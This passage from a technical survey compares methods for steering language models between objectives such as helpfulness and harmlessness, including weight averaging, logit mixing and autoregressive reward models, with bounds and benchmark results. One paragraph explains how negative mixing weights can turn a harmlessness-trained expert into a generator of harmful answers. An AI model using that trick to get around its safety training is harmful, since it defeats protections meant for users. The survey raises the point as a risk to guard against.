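The experts are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so every soup has $a=b$. The best soup for equal weights is (0, 0), which scores −5 on both objectives. The point (0.6, −0.6) scores −3.2 on both and dominates it. The best compromise takes $a$ mostly from expert 1, whose reward is more sensitive to $a$, and $b$ mostly from expert 2, but a soup must use the same mixing coefficient for both. Linear mode connectivity holds here even though the soup is dominated, so it doesn't guarantee Pareto optimality.

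Rame and colleagues bound this loss for two rewards whose curvatures differ by a factor of at most $M$ along each of a shared set of directions. Suppose each reward falls by $\Delta$ when we replace its own expert with the other one. At equal preference weights, the best soup then falls short of the optimum by at most

$$\frac{(M-1)^2}{4(M-1)^2+16M}\,\Delta$$

The bound is zero when the curvatures are equal, about 3% of $\Delta$ at $M=2$, about 17% at $M=10$, and never more than 25%. In the two-parameter example, $M=4$ and $\Delta=20$, so the bound is 1.8, exactly the gap between −5 and −3.2.

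A separate coefficient for each parameter would close the gap, but choosing the coefficients requires curvature estimates, which are hard to compute for networks with billions of parameters. Rame and colleagues also expect soups to do worse when the objectives are strongly opposed. The experts then end up further apart, which threatens connectivity, and the curvatures are likely to differ more, which loosens the bound. In one of their image-captioning experiments, adding a model trained on an equal mix of the two rewards improved the soups' Pareto front, so the original soups were not strictly Pareto-optimal.

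### Counterexamples with the KL penalty

The quadratic examples leave out the KL penalty. Shi and colleagues prove that, even with the penalty and perfectly trained experts, there are cases where no soup is optimal for the requested weights. Their example has three responses, three objectives that each give one point to a different response, a uniform reference model and $\beta=1$. The network has two layers, and they choose each expert's parameters so that the expert raises the logit of the response its objective rewards by exactly 1.

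Averaging applies the coefficient $\lambda_i$ to both layers. Multiplying the layers together then turns it into $\lambda_i^2$, so the soup's logits are $\lambda_1^2$, $\lambda_2^2$ and $\lambda_3^2$. For preference weights of 0, 1/3 and 2/3, the optimum has logits of 0, 1/3 and 2/3, or those numbers plus any constant $t$. A soup could match it only if

$$\sqrt{t}+\sqrt{t+\tfrac13}+\sqrt{t+\tfrac23}=1$$

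for some $t\ge0$. The left-hand side is already about 1.39 at $t=0$ and only grows from there, so no choice of coefficients works. Logit mixing gets the right answer immediately, since it weights the experts' logits directly.

The loss in this example is small, however. Setting the coefficients equal to the preference weights gives the three responses probabilities of 0.27, 0.30 and 0.42, compared with 0.23, 0.32 and 0.45 at the optimum. The soup's reward minus penalty is only about 0.005 below the optimum. Shi and colleagues also chose the experts' parameters by hand, and the theorem doesn't show that fine-tuning from a shared start would produce them. The theorem rules out a general guarantee for soups but gives little information about how far a typical soup falls short.

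There is one case in which a soup and logit mixing are exactly the same. If the experts differ only in the last linear layer, which turns the internal representation $h$ into logits, then

$$\Big(\sum_i w_iW_i\Big)h=\sum_i w_i\,(W_ih)$$

The left-hand side averages the layers' weights and the right-hand side averages the logits. The soup therefore has the same theoretical support as token-by-token logit mixing and makes the same errors over whole responses. The restriction also limits how much the experts can differ. Wang and colleagues tried a version of their method that keeps a separate copy of only this layer for each objective. They describe this version as theoretically grounded but less expressive.

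### When mixing separately trained experts is safe

Wang and colleagues give another bound on the damage from mixing imperfect experts. They study two experts whose reward minus KL penalty is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. Their result depends on *coverage*, meaning that neither expert gives a very low probability to something the other considers likely. They measure it with the largest ratio between the two experts' probabilities:

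$$C_{1,2}=\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi_2(y\mid x)}{\pi_1(y\mid x)}$$

$C_{2,1}$ is the same quantity with the experts swapped. If we mix the logits with coefficients $1-\lambda$ and $\lambda$, the shortfall is at most a constant multiple of

$$\Big((1-\lambda)\,C_{2,1}^{\lambda}+\lambda\,C_{1,2}^{1-\lambda}+p_{\min}^{-2}\Big)\,\varepsilon$$

where $p_{\min}$ is the lowest probability that either expert gives to any relevant output. The experts from the earlier example with responses A, B and C have a largest ratio of about 7.4 at $\beta=1$, so the two coverage terms add up to about 2.7 at equal weights. At $\beta=0.1$ they add up to about 22,000.

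The last term is a bigger problem. If the least likely relevant output has a probability of one in a thousand, $p_{\min}^{-2}$ is a million, even if the experts agree perfectly. The theorem shows that poor coverage is a risk, but the bound is too loose to give a useful guarantee for real experts. Wang and colleagues also prove the theorem only for logit mixing. They consider it instructive for weight averaging because the two methods are similar, but this similarity depends on the experts being close.

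To show what can go wrong without coverage, they use a prompt whose three outputs have exactly half the rewards of A, B and C, and leave out the KL penalty. Neither expert produces the compromise, so logit mixing can't either. In their experiments, soups also failed on this problem, while training directly on the intermediate preferences succeeded. They do not prove that soups must fail here.

From this they conclude that logit mixing can't produce new behaviour. That conclusion is too strong for experts trained with the penalty, since mixing ideal experts did recover B at $\beta=0.1$. Their example shows that mixing can fail completely without coverage, but not that it must fail whenever coverage is poor.

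### Training one network for every preference

Instead of combining finished experts, developers can train a single network under changing preference weights, either with prefix conditioning or by mixing sets of parameters that learn together. The method that Wang and colleagues call conditional language policy (CLP) does the latter. At each training step, the software draws a prompt and a set of preference weights, generates a response under those weights and rewards it accordingly. The usual objective is the expected weighted reward over a distribution $p$ of preference weights:

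$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{w\sim p}\big[J_w(\theta)\big]$$

Here $J_w(\theta)$ is the mean weighted reward when the network receives the weights $w$. Wang and colleagues also subtract a KL penalty, whose strength they can vary along with the preference weights. Both versions include intermediate trade-offs in the training objective, whereas training separate experts for single objectives does not directly optimize their mixture.

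The main assumption is that one network can do well at every setting. In theory, the complete solution is a collection of policies, and Wang and colleagues note that its size may grow exponentially with the number of objectives. They suggest that a single large model may be flexible enough to approximate the collection, but they don't prove it. Lee and colleagues explicitly assume that a single network comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable weighted reward for every $w$.

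If so, then when every weight is above zero, the network is approximately on the Pareto front. No other model can improve every objective by more than $\varepsilon$, because that would raise the weighted reward by more than $\varepsilon$. The guarantee is weaker for an objective with a small weight. If its weight is 0.1, another model could improve it by up to $10\varepsilon$ without lowering any other objective.

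The choice of $p$ matters when capacity or training time is limited. If one network could match every optimum exactly, the choice would hardly matter, because maximising each $J_w$ also maximises any average of them. Suppose training can lead to network X, which earns weighted rewards of 10 at one preference setting and 4 at another, or to network Y, which earns 7 and 6. If both settings are equally common in training, X has the higher average, 7 against 6.5. If the second setting makes up 80% of training, Y has the higher average, 6.2 against 5.2. Including every preference in $p$ doesn't ensure good performance on each one, since a one-point drop in reward on 1% of the training distribution lowers the average by only 0.01.

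Lee and colleagues found that no single choice among the fixed distributions they tried worked best for both of their objective pairs. They therefore propose a worst-case objective:

$$\max_\theta\;\inf_{p\in\mathcal P}\;\mathbb{E}_{w\sim p}\big[J_w(\theta)\big]$$

$\mathcal P$ is a set of candidate distributions, and the infimum is the lowest average over these distributions. If $\mathcal P$ contains every distribution, the lowest average comes from putting all the probability on the worst-served preference. In the example, Y then scores higher than X because its lower reward is 6 and X's is 4. Focusing on one preference can make training unstable, because the worst-served preference may change abruptly as the model improves. Lee and colleagues therefore restrict $\mathcal P$ to distributions that keep some spread, and their algorithm updates the distribution during training.

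The weighted reward for a preference can be low even when the model serves that preference as well as possible. If the best possible score is 2 on helpfulness and 10 on harmlessness, a user who cares only about helpfulness can get at most 2. The worst-case objective would then concentrate on that user even after the model had reached this limit. Measuring the shortfall from each preference's optimum would solve this, but finding those optima requires the per-preference training that the method is meant to avoid. Lee and colleagues reduce the effect of reward scale by using ranks within each batch to choose which preferences to emphasise, while still training the model on the raw weighted reward.

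### Trade-offs that linear weights miss

Per-preference training, logit mixing and most conditioned networks all aim at a weighted sum of rewards, and some reasonable compromises never maximise such a sum. Suppose there are three possible responses to a prompt:

| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 4 | 0 |
| Refusal | 0 | 4 |
| Partial answer | 1.5 | 1.5 |

No response dominates another, so all three are Pareto-optimal. With a weight of $w$ on helpfulness, their weighted rewards are $4w$, $4(1-w)$ and 1.5. The larger of the first two is always at least 2, so the partial answer never has the highest weighted reward. If it scored 2.5 on both objectives, it would have the highest reward for every $w$ between 0.375 and 0.625.

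On a graph of the two scores, all points with the same weighted reward lie on a straight line, and the weights set its slope. Maximising the weighted reward means moving the line outwards until it touches the last achievable point. The line can touch points where the front bulges outwards, but not points inside a dent. The points it can touch are called *supported*, and Lee and colleagues note that per-preference training with positive weights finds supported solutions.

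A set is *convex* if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. The scores of the three individual responses don't form a convex set, but the mean scores achievable by choosing among them at random, with any probabilities, do. For example, a model could toss a coin between the full answer and the refusal, for a mean score of (2, 2), which is better on both objectives than the partial answer's (1.5, 1.5). Maximizing a linearly weighted sum of the scores therefore sacrifices no mean score by never choosing the partial answer. A user who wants one cautious but useful response still loses out, because each toss produces either a full answer or a refusal.

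The same thing can happen across prompts. A model that fully answers half the test prompts and refuses the other half also averages (2, 2). A plot of mean scores can therefore show a well-filled front even if no individual response is a compromise. Real networks can't represent every probability distribution, so even their mean scores may not form a convex set.

The middle of the front can be hard to reach even when the front is convex. At equal weights, the full answer, the refusal and every random mixture of the two have the same weighted reward. Any small change in the weights makes one of the extremes optimal, just as in the task with fish and wood. The KL penalty smooths this jump. If the three responses have equal reference probabilities and $\beta=1$, moving $w$ from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the odds of a full answer over a refusal only from 0.92 to 1.08. With $\beta=0.01$, the odds go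 from about 1 in 3,000 to about 3,000 to 1. The partial answer isn't the most likely response at any of these settings.

The model would choose the partial answer if it maximised the smaller of the two scores for each response, since that minimum is 1.5 for the partial answer and 0 for the others. The minimum must be taken for each response separately, because taking the minimum of the mean scores would favour the coin toss. Wang and colleagues list non-linear combinations as a direction for future work. These would be harder to build from separately trained experts, from which each reward can be recovered only up to an unknown constant for each prompt. That constant does not change how a weighted sum ranks responses, but it can change which of two scores is smaller.

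## Experiments on control during decoding

Decoding methods leave trained networks unchanged and apply the preference weights while the model generates text, either at every token or once per block of tokens. The steering signal can come from several expert models, value models, or a reward model that scores the next token directly.

### One step of each design

Suppose a user asks how to open a locked suitcase, and the likeliest first words of the answer are "First", "If" and "Sorry". A frozen base model and two models trained for single objectives give them these probabilities:

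| Next token | Base model | Helpfulness model | Harmlessness model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| If | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Sorry | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

Logit mixing uses the last two columns as experts and leaves out the base model. It scores each token by the weighted geometric mean of the experts' probabilities, so equal weights give scores of 0.26, 0.32 and 0.16. MOD always picks the highest-scoring token, so the answer starts with "If", perhaps as in "If the suitcase is yours". With a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, the scores are 0.47, 0.27 and 0.08, and the answer starts with "First". The top token changes from "If" to "First" at a helpfulness weight of about 0.57. Raising the weight from 0.6 to 0.9 therefore doesn't change this token, though it may change a later one.

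An *autoregressive reward model* also produces a probability for every next token, but the software multiplies these probabilities by those of the frozen base model. If the last two columns come from two such reward models, equal weights and $\beta=1$ give "First" a probability of 51%, "If" 37% and "Sorry" 12%. "First" now leads because the base model gives it a high probability. A smaller $\beta$ gives the reward models more influence, and at $\beta=0.25$ "If" becomes the most likely token.

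Value-guided decoding often works on blocks of tokens, though it can also work on single tokens. For each block, the base model generates several candidate continuations, a value model for each objective predicts the final reward after each candidate, and the software keeps the candidate with the highest weighted value.

| Candidate block | Helpfulness value | Harmlessness value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
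| 2 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

A weight of 0.9 on helpfulness selects block 1, equal weights select block 2, and a weight of 0.1 selects block 3. The base model then generates candidates for the next block.

These value models predict the reward as if the base model will write the rest without guidance, so they undervalue openings from which later guidance could reach a higher reward. Suppose one token leads to a reward of 1 for certain and another leads to 0 or 2 with even odds. Both have a value of 1, but the exact optimum at $\beta=1$ boosts the second token about 1.5 times as much as the first, because later steps can favour continuations with a reward of 2.

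The designs build on earlier work on simpler kinds of control. FUDGE (2021) trained a model to predict from an unfinished text whether the finished one would have a wanted attribute. DExperts (2021) shifted a model's logits by the difference between those of a model tuned on desirable text and those of one tuned on undesirable text. Controlled Decoding (2023) used value models to choose whole blocks of text, which takes far fewer evaluations than scoring candidates at every token. In *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025) still train their value models as FUDGE did, to predict the score of the finished text from every position in a response.

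| Design | What runs at each step | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Logit mixing | One expert per objective | The logits of every expert, and a shared vocabulary |
| Value-guided blocks | The base model and one value model per objective | The ability to sample several continuations from any point |
| Autoregressive reward model | The base model and one reward model per objective, or one for all | The logits of every model, and a shared vocabulary |

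The shared vocabulary matters because the software multiplies probabilities token by token. A value model returns one number for a piece of text, so in principle it could use a different tokenizer. Experts for logit mixing can differ in size and architecture, which weight averaging would not allow. Several experts need considerably less memory if they are adapters on one base model.

### MOD against per-preference training

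Shi and colleagues tested MOD on three tasks with seven-billion-parameter models that are now several generations old. They trained the experts with reinforcement learning for two of the tasks and with direct preference optimisation (DPO) for the third. DPO learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. On the third task they compared MOD with MODPO, a version of DPO that needs a new training run for each setting of the preference weights.

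| Task | Base model | Objectives | MOD against per-preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts | Llama 2 7B | Quality and faithfulness | Generally better front |
| Conversation with an assistant | Llama 2 7B | Helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, in pairs | Worse when balancing harmlessness and humour |
| Safety | Alpaca-7B | Better answers and safer answers | Slightly worse |

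Ideal training for each preference would reach the optimum that MOD approximates, but real training runs fall short of it. MOD may have won because its experts came closer to their own optima than the retrained models did to the optimum for the weighted objective.

MOD may also have earned higher rewards simply by drifting further from the reference model, which the comparison did not control for. Because MOD picks the top token instead of sampling from a distribution, Shi and colleagues could not measure its KL divergence from the reference model. They acknowledge that higher rewards alone don't fully establish that a method is better, and they offer sample responses as evidence that the drift was small. All the scores on these tasks came from reward models.

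Logit mixing also accepts negative weights, as long as the weights still sum to one. On the safety task, Shi and colleagues moved the weights from (1, 0) to (5, −4), which rewards harmful answers. The harmlessness score fell steadily from −8.26 to −14.88, while helpfulness rose from 7.28 to 8.68 and then dropped to 7.49 at the last setting. An attacker could therefore use an expert trained to be harmless to produce harmful answers, without first training a harmful model. To prevent this, anyone who lets users set the weights would have to restrict the allowed range.

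#### Combining three Tülu models

In their largest test, Shi and colleagues combined three finished models from the Tülu 2 family: a 7B model for coding, a 13B model for safety and a 13B model for general answer quality. They measured performance with benchmarks rather than reward models. BBH contains hard reasoning problems, GSM contains school mathematics problems, Toxigen measures toxic output, and Codex@1 is the share of coding problems solved at the first attempt.

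| Model, or weights on coding, safety and general quality | Codex@1 | GSM | BBH | Toxigen (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding model, 7B | 41.7 | 33.0 | 49.1 | 5.0 |
| Safety model, 13B | 26.2 | 45.5 | 48.3 | 0.0 |
| General model, 13B | 27.4 | 49.5 | 49.4 | 1.1 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.34 | 22.0 | 48.5 | 55.7 | 0.01 |
| 0.57, 0.10, 0.33 | 35.4 | 49.0 | 55.0 | 0.63 |
| 0.75, 0.10, 0.15 | 45.1 | 44.0 | 53.0 | 0.58 |

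Coding scores rise with the coding model's weight, and at a weight of 0.75 the mixture beats the coding model. All three mixtures also beat every individual model on BBH. But at equal weights, the mixture scores lower on coding than any of its members, so a mixture's score doesn't always fall between those of its members.

Shi and colleagues summarise the last row as a gain of 7.9% to 33.3% on three benchmarks, with toxicity close to zero. The gain is relative to the coding model alone. On school mathematics, where the gain is largest, the general model alone scores 49.5 and the mixture scores 44. The mixture also runs 33 billion parameters for every token, against seven billion for the coding model. The theory gives little support here, because the coding model learned by imitating examples and does not share a reference model with the other two. The test does show that the method can work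 outside its assumptions, at least for the three weightings that Shi and colleagues tried.

### GenARM: scoring the next token directly

Logit mixing requires a fine-tuned expert for each objective, and ideally one as large as the model that the user wants. Guiding a frozen model with smaller reward models avoids this, but an ordinary reward model learns from complete responses and its scores for half-finished ones are unreliable. The alternative of finishing the response for every candidate token is very slow. Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, solve this by changing the form of the reward. Their reward for a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities under a second language model $\pi_r$:

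$$r(x,y)=\sum_t\log\pi_r(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

They train $\pi_r$ on the usual preference pairs, so that preferred responses get higher totals than rejected ones. Every token then has its own score. In one of their examples, a reward model for harmlessness gave high scores to "respect" and "kind" and low ones to "ignore" and "cruel". With one reward model per objective, the next-token rule is

$$\pi(y_t)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y_t)\prod_i\pi_r^{(i)}(y_t)^{w_i/\beta}$$

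where every probability depends on the prompt and the text so far.

Restricting rewards to log-probabilities loses no generality in principle, because any reward becomes a log-probability if we subtract a constant that depends only on the prompt, and this constant doesn't affect the optimum. But the proof is about whole responses, while GenARM multiplies next-token probabilities and rescales at each step. Like token-by-token logit mixing, it therefore leaves out the correction for future disagreement.

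Xu and colleagues first tested GenARM on a single objective, general human preference. On 300 prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge, a guided 7B Llama model won 48% of comparisons with a DPO-trained version and lost 45%. It won 65% and lost 26% against ARGS, which applies an ordinary reward model to unfinished text.

For the test with two objectives, GenARM trained reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness on the PKU-SafeRLHF-10K dataset and used them to guide Alpaca-7B. GPT-4 compared the guided model's answers to 500 prompts with those of the unguided model. GenARM's trade-offs between helpfulness and harmlessness were about as good as those from training a separate model for each preference.

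In this test, Xu and colleagues kept the helpfulness exponent plus 0.2 times the harmlessness exponent equal to 1. The helpfulness exponent therefore ranged from 0 to 1 and the harmlessness exponent from 0 to 5, unlike ordinary preference weights. This is a sensible way to handle reward models whose signals differ in strength, but someone had to choose the factor of 0.2 before the control was useful.

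The most practical result is that a small reward model can steer a much larger frozen model, which is called *weak-to-strong guidance*. Xu and colleagues trained one 7B reward model, used it to guide Tülu 2 models of 7B, 13B and 70B, and measured win rates on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2. Guidance did better than DPO training at 7B and nearly matched it at 13B. At 70B, it recovered more than 70% of the improvement that DPO training gives. This test again had a single objective. The 7B reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness also steered Alpaca-65B along a front between the two objectives, but Xu and colleagues lacked the resources to train models of that size for comparison.

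### PARM and UniARM: one reward model for all preferences

GenARM's reward models never learn about one another, and all of them must run for every token. Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *PARM*, replace them with a single autoregressive reward model whose parameters depend on the preference weights. PARM inserts a small square matrix between an adapter's two factors, $B$ and $A$:

$$\theta(w)=\theta_0+s\,\big(B_1W_1A_1+B_2W_2(w)A_2\big)$$

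Here $s$ is a scaling constant. The first product is the same for every user. In the second, $W_2$ is a linear function of the preference weights $w$. Lin and colleagues give each part a rank of 4, so $W_2$ has 16 entries. With two objectives, the map from $w$ to $W_2$ has about 32 learned numbers for each adapted matrix. Each training step draws random preference weights, builds the corresponding reward model and minimises the weighted sum of the objectives' losses.

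Lin and colleagues prove that $BWA$ can vary over $r^2$ dimensions while $BA$ spans only $r$, and conclude that their form is more expressive. This is true if $B$ and $A$ are fixed. For any single setting of the preference weights, though, one could absorb $W$ into $B$ and get an ordinary adapter of the same rank. The advantage is that the reward model can change more between settings, which is what steering needs.

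They tested the method on the same safety dataset with Alpaca-7B, using eleven weight settings and two reward models as scorers. Besides hypervolume, they report the *mean inner product*, which is the reward weighted as requested, averaged over all settings. Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026) later repeated the comparison in *UniARM* and added a revised design.

| Method | Hypervolume, 2025 test | Mean inner product, 2025 test | Hypervolume, 2026 test | Mean inner product, 2026 test |
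|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOD | 89.96 | 2.15 | 88.73 | 2.36 |
| GenARM | 99.34 | 0.80 | 97.68 | 1.78 |
| PARM | 113.38 | 2.59 | 108.95 | 2.75 |
| UniARM | not tested | not tested | 129.16 | 3.58 |

GenARM has a larger hypervolume than MOD but a lower mean inner product in both tests. It can reach good trade-offs between the objectives, but the requested weights don't reliably produce the right ones. Part of the reason may be the scale of its reward models. Lin and colleagues used weights that sum to one with $\beta=1$, so the harmlessness exponent never exceeded 1, whereas it went up to 5 in GenARM's own experiment.

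The mean inner product is also the less stable of the two measures. GenARM's value more than doubled between the tests, which had different maximum response lengths (1,024 and 512 tokens) and may have differed in other ways. PARM's lead over GenARM on this measure fell from 224% to about 54%. The methods ranked in the same order by hypervolume in both tests, and PARM's lead stayed between 11% and 15%. Neither measure counts reversals, so a high value does not show that every increase in a weight has the intended effect.

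UniARM changes how the preference enters the reward model. Xie and colleagues argue that PARM's separate components for each objective pick up overlapping features and interfere with one another. Their reward model computes one set of shared features $h'$ for all preferences, and the preference weights then only rescale and shift them:

$$\tilde h=(1+\gamma)\odot h'+\eta$$

The symbol $\odot$ means that each feature has its own multiplier. A small network computes $\gamma$ and $\eta$ from embeddings of short descriptions of the objectives, mixed according to the preference weights. If a feature has the value 2, one preference might turn it into $1.2\times2+0.1=2.5$ and another into $0.7\times2-0.3=1.1$. The reward model in UniARM learns which response is better on each objective, and a second training loss also teaches it which has the higher weighted score overall.

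An ablation separates the effects of the two changes. The new architecture alone raised hypervolume from 108.95 to 123.53, and adding the extra loss raised it to 129.16, so roughly three quarters of the gain came from the architecture. With only the rescaling, and neither the shared adapter nor the extra loss, hypervolume fell to 99.52, below PARM.

Xie and colleagues use open-source reward models both to label UniARM's training pairs and to score the test responses. If these are the same models, some of the gains may come from UniARM learning their quirks. The base model, Alpaca-7B, dates from 2023, and the gains might be smaller on a current model that already handles most safety prompts well.

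When 7B reward models guided Alpaca-65B, the methods ranked in the same order, but the differences between them were smaller. In the 2025 test, PARM had a hypervolume of 121.73 and GenARM 114.76, while a variant of MOD that guides the large model with small experts had 96.57. In the 2026 test, UniARM had 131.81, PARM 120.85 and GenARM 111.72. UniARM's lead over PARM was 9%, half its lead on the 7B model.

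Both groups also tried three objectives: helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. Lin and colleagues used 1.1B reward models to guide a 7B Llama 2 chat model and tested 36 settings of the weights. PARM's hypervolume was 82.12 and GenARM's was 44.38, by far the largest difference in these experiments. When Xie and colleagues guided a 13B Tülu 2 model with 7B reward models, PARM led GenARM by only 119.16 to 97.37, and UniARM reached 125.62. Joint training may matter more when the reward model is very small, but the two tests differ in too many other ways to tell.

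### Letting the system set the weights

So far the user has chosen the preference weights and the software has kept them fixed. Son and colleagues point out that in practice the right weights are often unknown, and that an objective such as safety should never drop too low whatever the others gain. Their method, robust multi-objective decoding (RMOD), takes no weights from the user. It treats each step as a game between the text and an opponent who chooses the weights that make the text look worst:

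$$\max_\pi\;\min_w\;\;\lambda\sum_i w_i\,V_i(\pi)\;-\;\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

$V_i(\pi)$ is the expected value for objective $i$ if the next block comes from $\pi$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of reward relative to drift from the frozen model. For any fixed weights on the objectives, the best $\pi$ has an exponential form. Substituting it back leaves a convex problem in the weights alone, which takes little compute to solve because there are only a few weights. The software samples several blocks from the frozen model and computes their values. It starts from equal weights, adjusts them repeatedly towards the worst case, and then keeps the block with the highest weighted value. If each block is a complete response, this is best-of-$n$ sampling with automatically chosen weights.

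Son and colleagues tested RMOD on several datasets with up to ten objectives and reported better worst-case rewards and win rates than the baselines. A large $\lambda$ puts most of the weight on one objective, while a small one spreads it across the objectives.

RMOD doesn't let the user choose the weights. In the suitcase example, if the three candidate blocks are equally likely and $\lambda=1$, the worst-case weights put all the weight on harmlessness, and RMOD picks block 3. A user who wanted a weight of 0.9 on helpfulness would have got block 1 with that weight. Block 2 would also have been better than block 3 for the worst-served objective, since its lower value is 1.2 and block 3's is 1.0. The game protects the objectives only on average over the distribution $\pi$, so picking a single block loses that protection until a later step can correct the balance.

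RMOD's choice also depends on the zero point of each reward model. With fixed weights, adding 2 to every harmlessness value doesn't change the choice, because every block's score rises by the same amount. Under RMOD, the same change makes helpfulness the lowest-scoring objective, so all the weight moves to it and the choice switches from block 3 to block 1. Objectives that can't improve are also a problem. If humour is among the objectives and a user asks for help with a tax form, there may be no funny continuation. The worst-case weights then go to humour, even though the user probably has little interest in it, and small prediction errors in its value model may decide which block is chosen.

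*MATO* describes a compromise in which the user sets initial weights and the system adjusts them as the text grows. It needs no trained reward models. The reward for an objective is $\beta$ times the log of a ratio between two probabilities of a token, one with a description of the objective in the prompt and one without it. If an instruction to be concise doubles a token's probability, the token earns $0.69\beta$ for conciseness. The software adds up these rewards over the text so far and computes

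$$w_i\;\propto\;w_i^{\mathrm{init}}\,e^{-R_i/\tau}$$

where $R_i$ is the total for objective $i$. Objectives that have fallen behind gain weight. A large $\tau$ keeps the weights near the user's choice, and a small one lets the system override it.

MATO uses those weights to take a weighted geometric mean of the model's predictions under the separate instructions. To keep the text coherent, it multiplies this mean by the model's prediction under a single prompt that states all the objectives and the user's initial weights. Finally, it applies a series of small updates, 80 per token in the experiments, that exaggerate the difference from the model's unprompted prediction.

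The adjustment slightly improves results for the worst-served objective. GPT-4o scored Qwen3-0.6B's answers to queries with four preferences each, giving a score from 1 to 5 on every preference. The mean score on each answer's worst preference was 1.87 with the full method, 1.80 with fixed weights, 1.83 without the small updates, and 1.62 with fixed weights and no small updates. Four equal preferences are a favourable case for automatic balancing, because the system's objective matches the user's.

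When the user wants an unequal balance, the weight updates can work against that preference. Suppose the initial weights are 0.8 and 0.2, with $\tau=1$ as in the experiments. If the first objective's total is one point ahead, its weight falls to 0.60, and if it is five points ahead, to 0.03. A lead of 0.05 per token would reach five points after 100 tokens. In practice the falling weight would slow the lead's growth, and the formula would push the totals towards a fixed gap instead of one that grows with the text. Asking for 0.8 rather than 0.5 widens that gap by about 1.4 points ($\tau\ln 4$), whether the answer has 50 tokens or 500.

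The combined prompt still includes the user's weights at every step, which may be why MATO remained steerable when the weights on helpfulness and humour varied. In that test, on Qwen3-8B, MATO had a better Pareto front than the other training-free methods. According to the paper's appendix, however, constant offsets can distort the comparison between MATO's totals, as they do with RMOD's values.

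## Experiments on averaged weights and jointly trained adapters

Averaging weights applies the preference once, before generation starts, instead of at every token. The practice began with *model soups*, in which Wortsman and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned one model several times with different training settings and averaged the resulting weights to get a single, better model. Rame and colleagues reused the name but fine-tuned each model on a different reward, so that each model's share of the average set the balance between objectives.

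### Rewarded soups

Weight averaging trains one expert per reward from a shared starting point, then averages the experts' parameters, with coefficients that equal the preference weights or come from a search on validation prompts. In their 2023 language experiments, Rame and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B with adapters and PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The tasks were summarising Reuters news and Reddit posts, answering Stack Exchange questions, writing film reviews and acting as an assistant. Most tests combined two experts, but one test on the assistant task averaged four equally. In the two-expert tests, the averaged models' scores lay above the straight line between the two experts' scores, as linear mode connectivity requires, and their front passed through the point reached by a model trained on the average of the two rewards.

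Only the summarising tasks used reward models for clearly different qualities, one for completeness and one for factuality. In the other tasks, the reward models all assessed whether the answer was adequate and differed mainly in architecture and training. Averaging experts trained for such similar objectives is a weak test of steering between conflicting ones.

The summarising tasks are also the only text tasks with full comparisons to per-preference training. The numbers are areas between the front and an ideal point, so lower is better.

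| Task | Soups of two experts | Per-preference training |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters news | 0.367 | 0.340 |
| Reddit posts | 1.176 | 1.186 |

The soups' area was about 8% larger on news and 1% smaller on Reddit posts. So two training runs came close to the results of many runs, at least for a 2023 model scored by the same reward models used to train it.

*Personalized Soups* (Jang and colleagues, 2023) used the same kind of merging to tailor a model to individual users. According to Wang and colleagues, its preferences are binary, so a user includes or omits each reward instead of giving it a graded weight.

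### Training the experts on mixed rewards

An average of single-reward experts can miss the best compromise when one reward is more sensitive to the parameters than the other. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, respond by changing what the experts learn. Each expert still favours one objective, but its training reward also includes the others. With $n$ objectives, expert $i$ trains on

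$$h_i = b\,r_i+\frac{1-b}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}r_j$$

where $b$, the skew setting, is the share of the expert's main objective. With three objectives and $b=0.6$, the shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Rewarded soups correspond to $b=1$.

The earlier one-parameter example shows why this can help. Its rewards were $R_1=-4(t-1)^2$ and $R_2=-(t+1)^2$, and the best model for equal preference weights was at $t=0.6$. Averaging the single-reward experts gives $t=0$. With $b=0.6$, the experts are at about 0.71 and 0.45, and their average of 0.58 is very close to the best value. Xie and colleagues make the same point with a two-parameter example.

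Since each expert already contains a mixture, the coefficients can no longer equal the requested weights. The software instead solves for coefficients that make the experts' training shares add up to the request. For two objectives and $b=0.6$, the equations are

$$0.6\lambda_1+0.4\lambda_2=w_1,\qquad 0.4\lambda_1+0.6\lambda_2=w_2$$

A request for (0.6, 0.4) gives coefficients of 1 and 0, which reproduce the first expert. A request for (0.8, 0.2) gives 2 and −1, so the software doubles the first expert's parameters and subtracts the second's, which takes the model beyond both experts. A request for (1, 0) gives 3 and −2.

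When Xie and colleagues skipped this step and used the preference weights directly as coefficients, the results were worse than the full method's on all three pairs of objectives they tried, and worse than rewarded soups on one of them. Without the step, even a request for (1, 0) returns an expert trained with shares of 0.6 and 0.4, so the user cannot reach the ends of the range.

Extrapolating this far could be costly. In the one-parameter example, the weighted reward falls short of the best possible value by these amounts:

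| Experts | All weight on objective 1 | Equal weights | All weight on objective 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward each | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Mixed, $b=0.8$ | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.50 |
| Mixed, $b=0.6$ | 0.22 | less than 0.01 | 0.87 |

Mixed experts are much better in the middle of the range and worse at the ends, and a smaller $b$ strengthens both effects. With real models, however, Xie and colleagues report that the extrapolated models outperformed the single-reward experts even at the ends.

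They attribute this partly to steadier training. When they trained a model on factuality alone, it drifted quickly from its starting point and reached a KL divergence limit that ended the run early. Runs with mixed rewards lasted longer and reached higher factuality, even though factuality had less weight in their reward. Some of the advantage may therefore come from avoiding unstable training, and better-tuned single-reward experts might narrow the gap.

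The main test of the skew setting used T5-large, a small, old model, to answer questions from supplied texts. Reward models scored the answers for factuality, relevance and completeness. The results are reported as hypervolumes.

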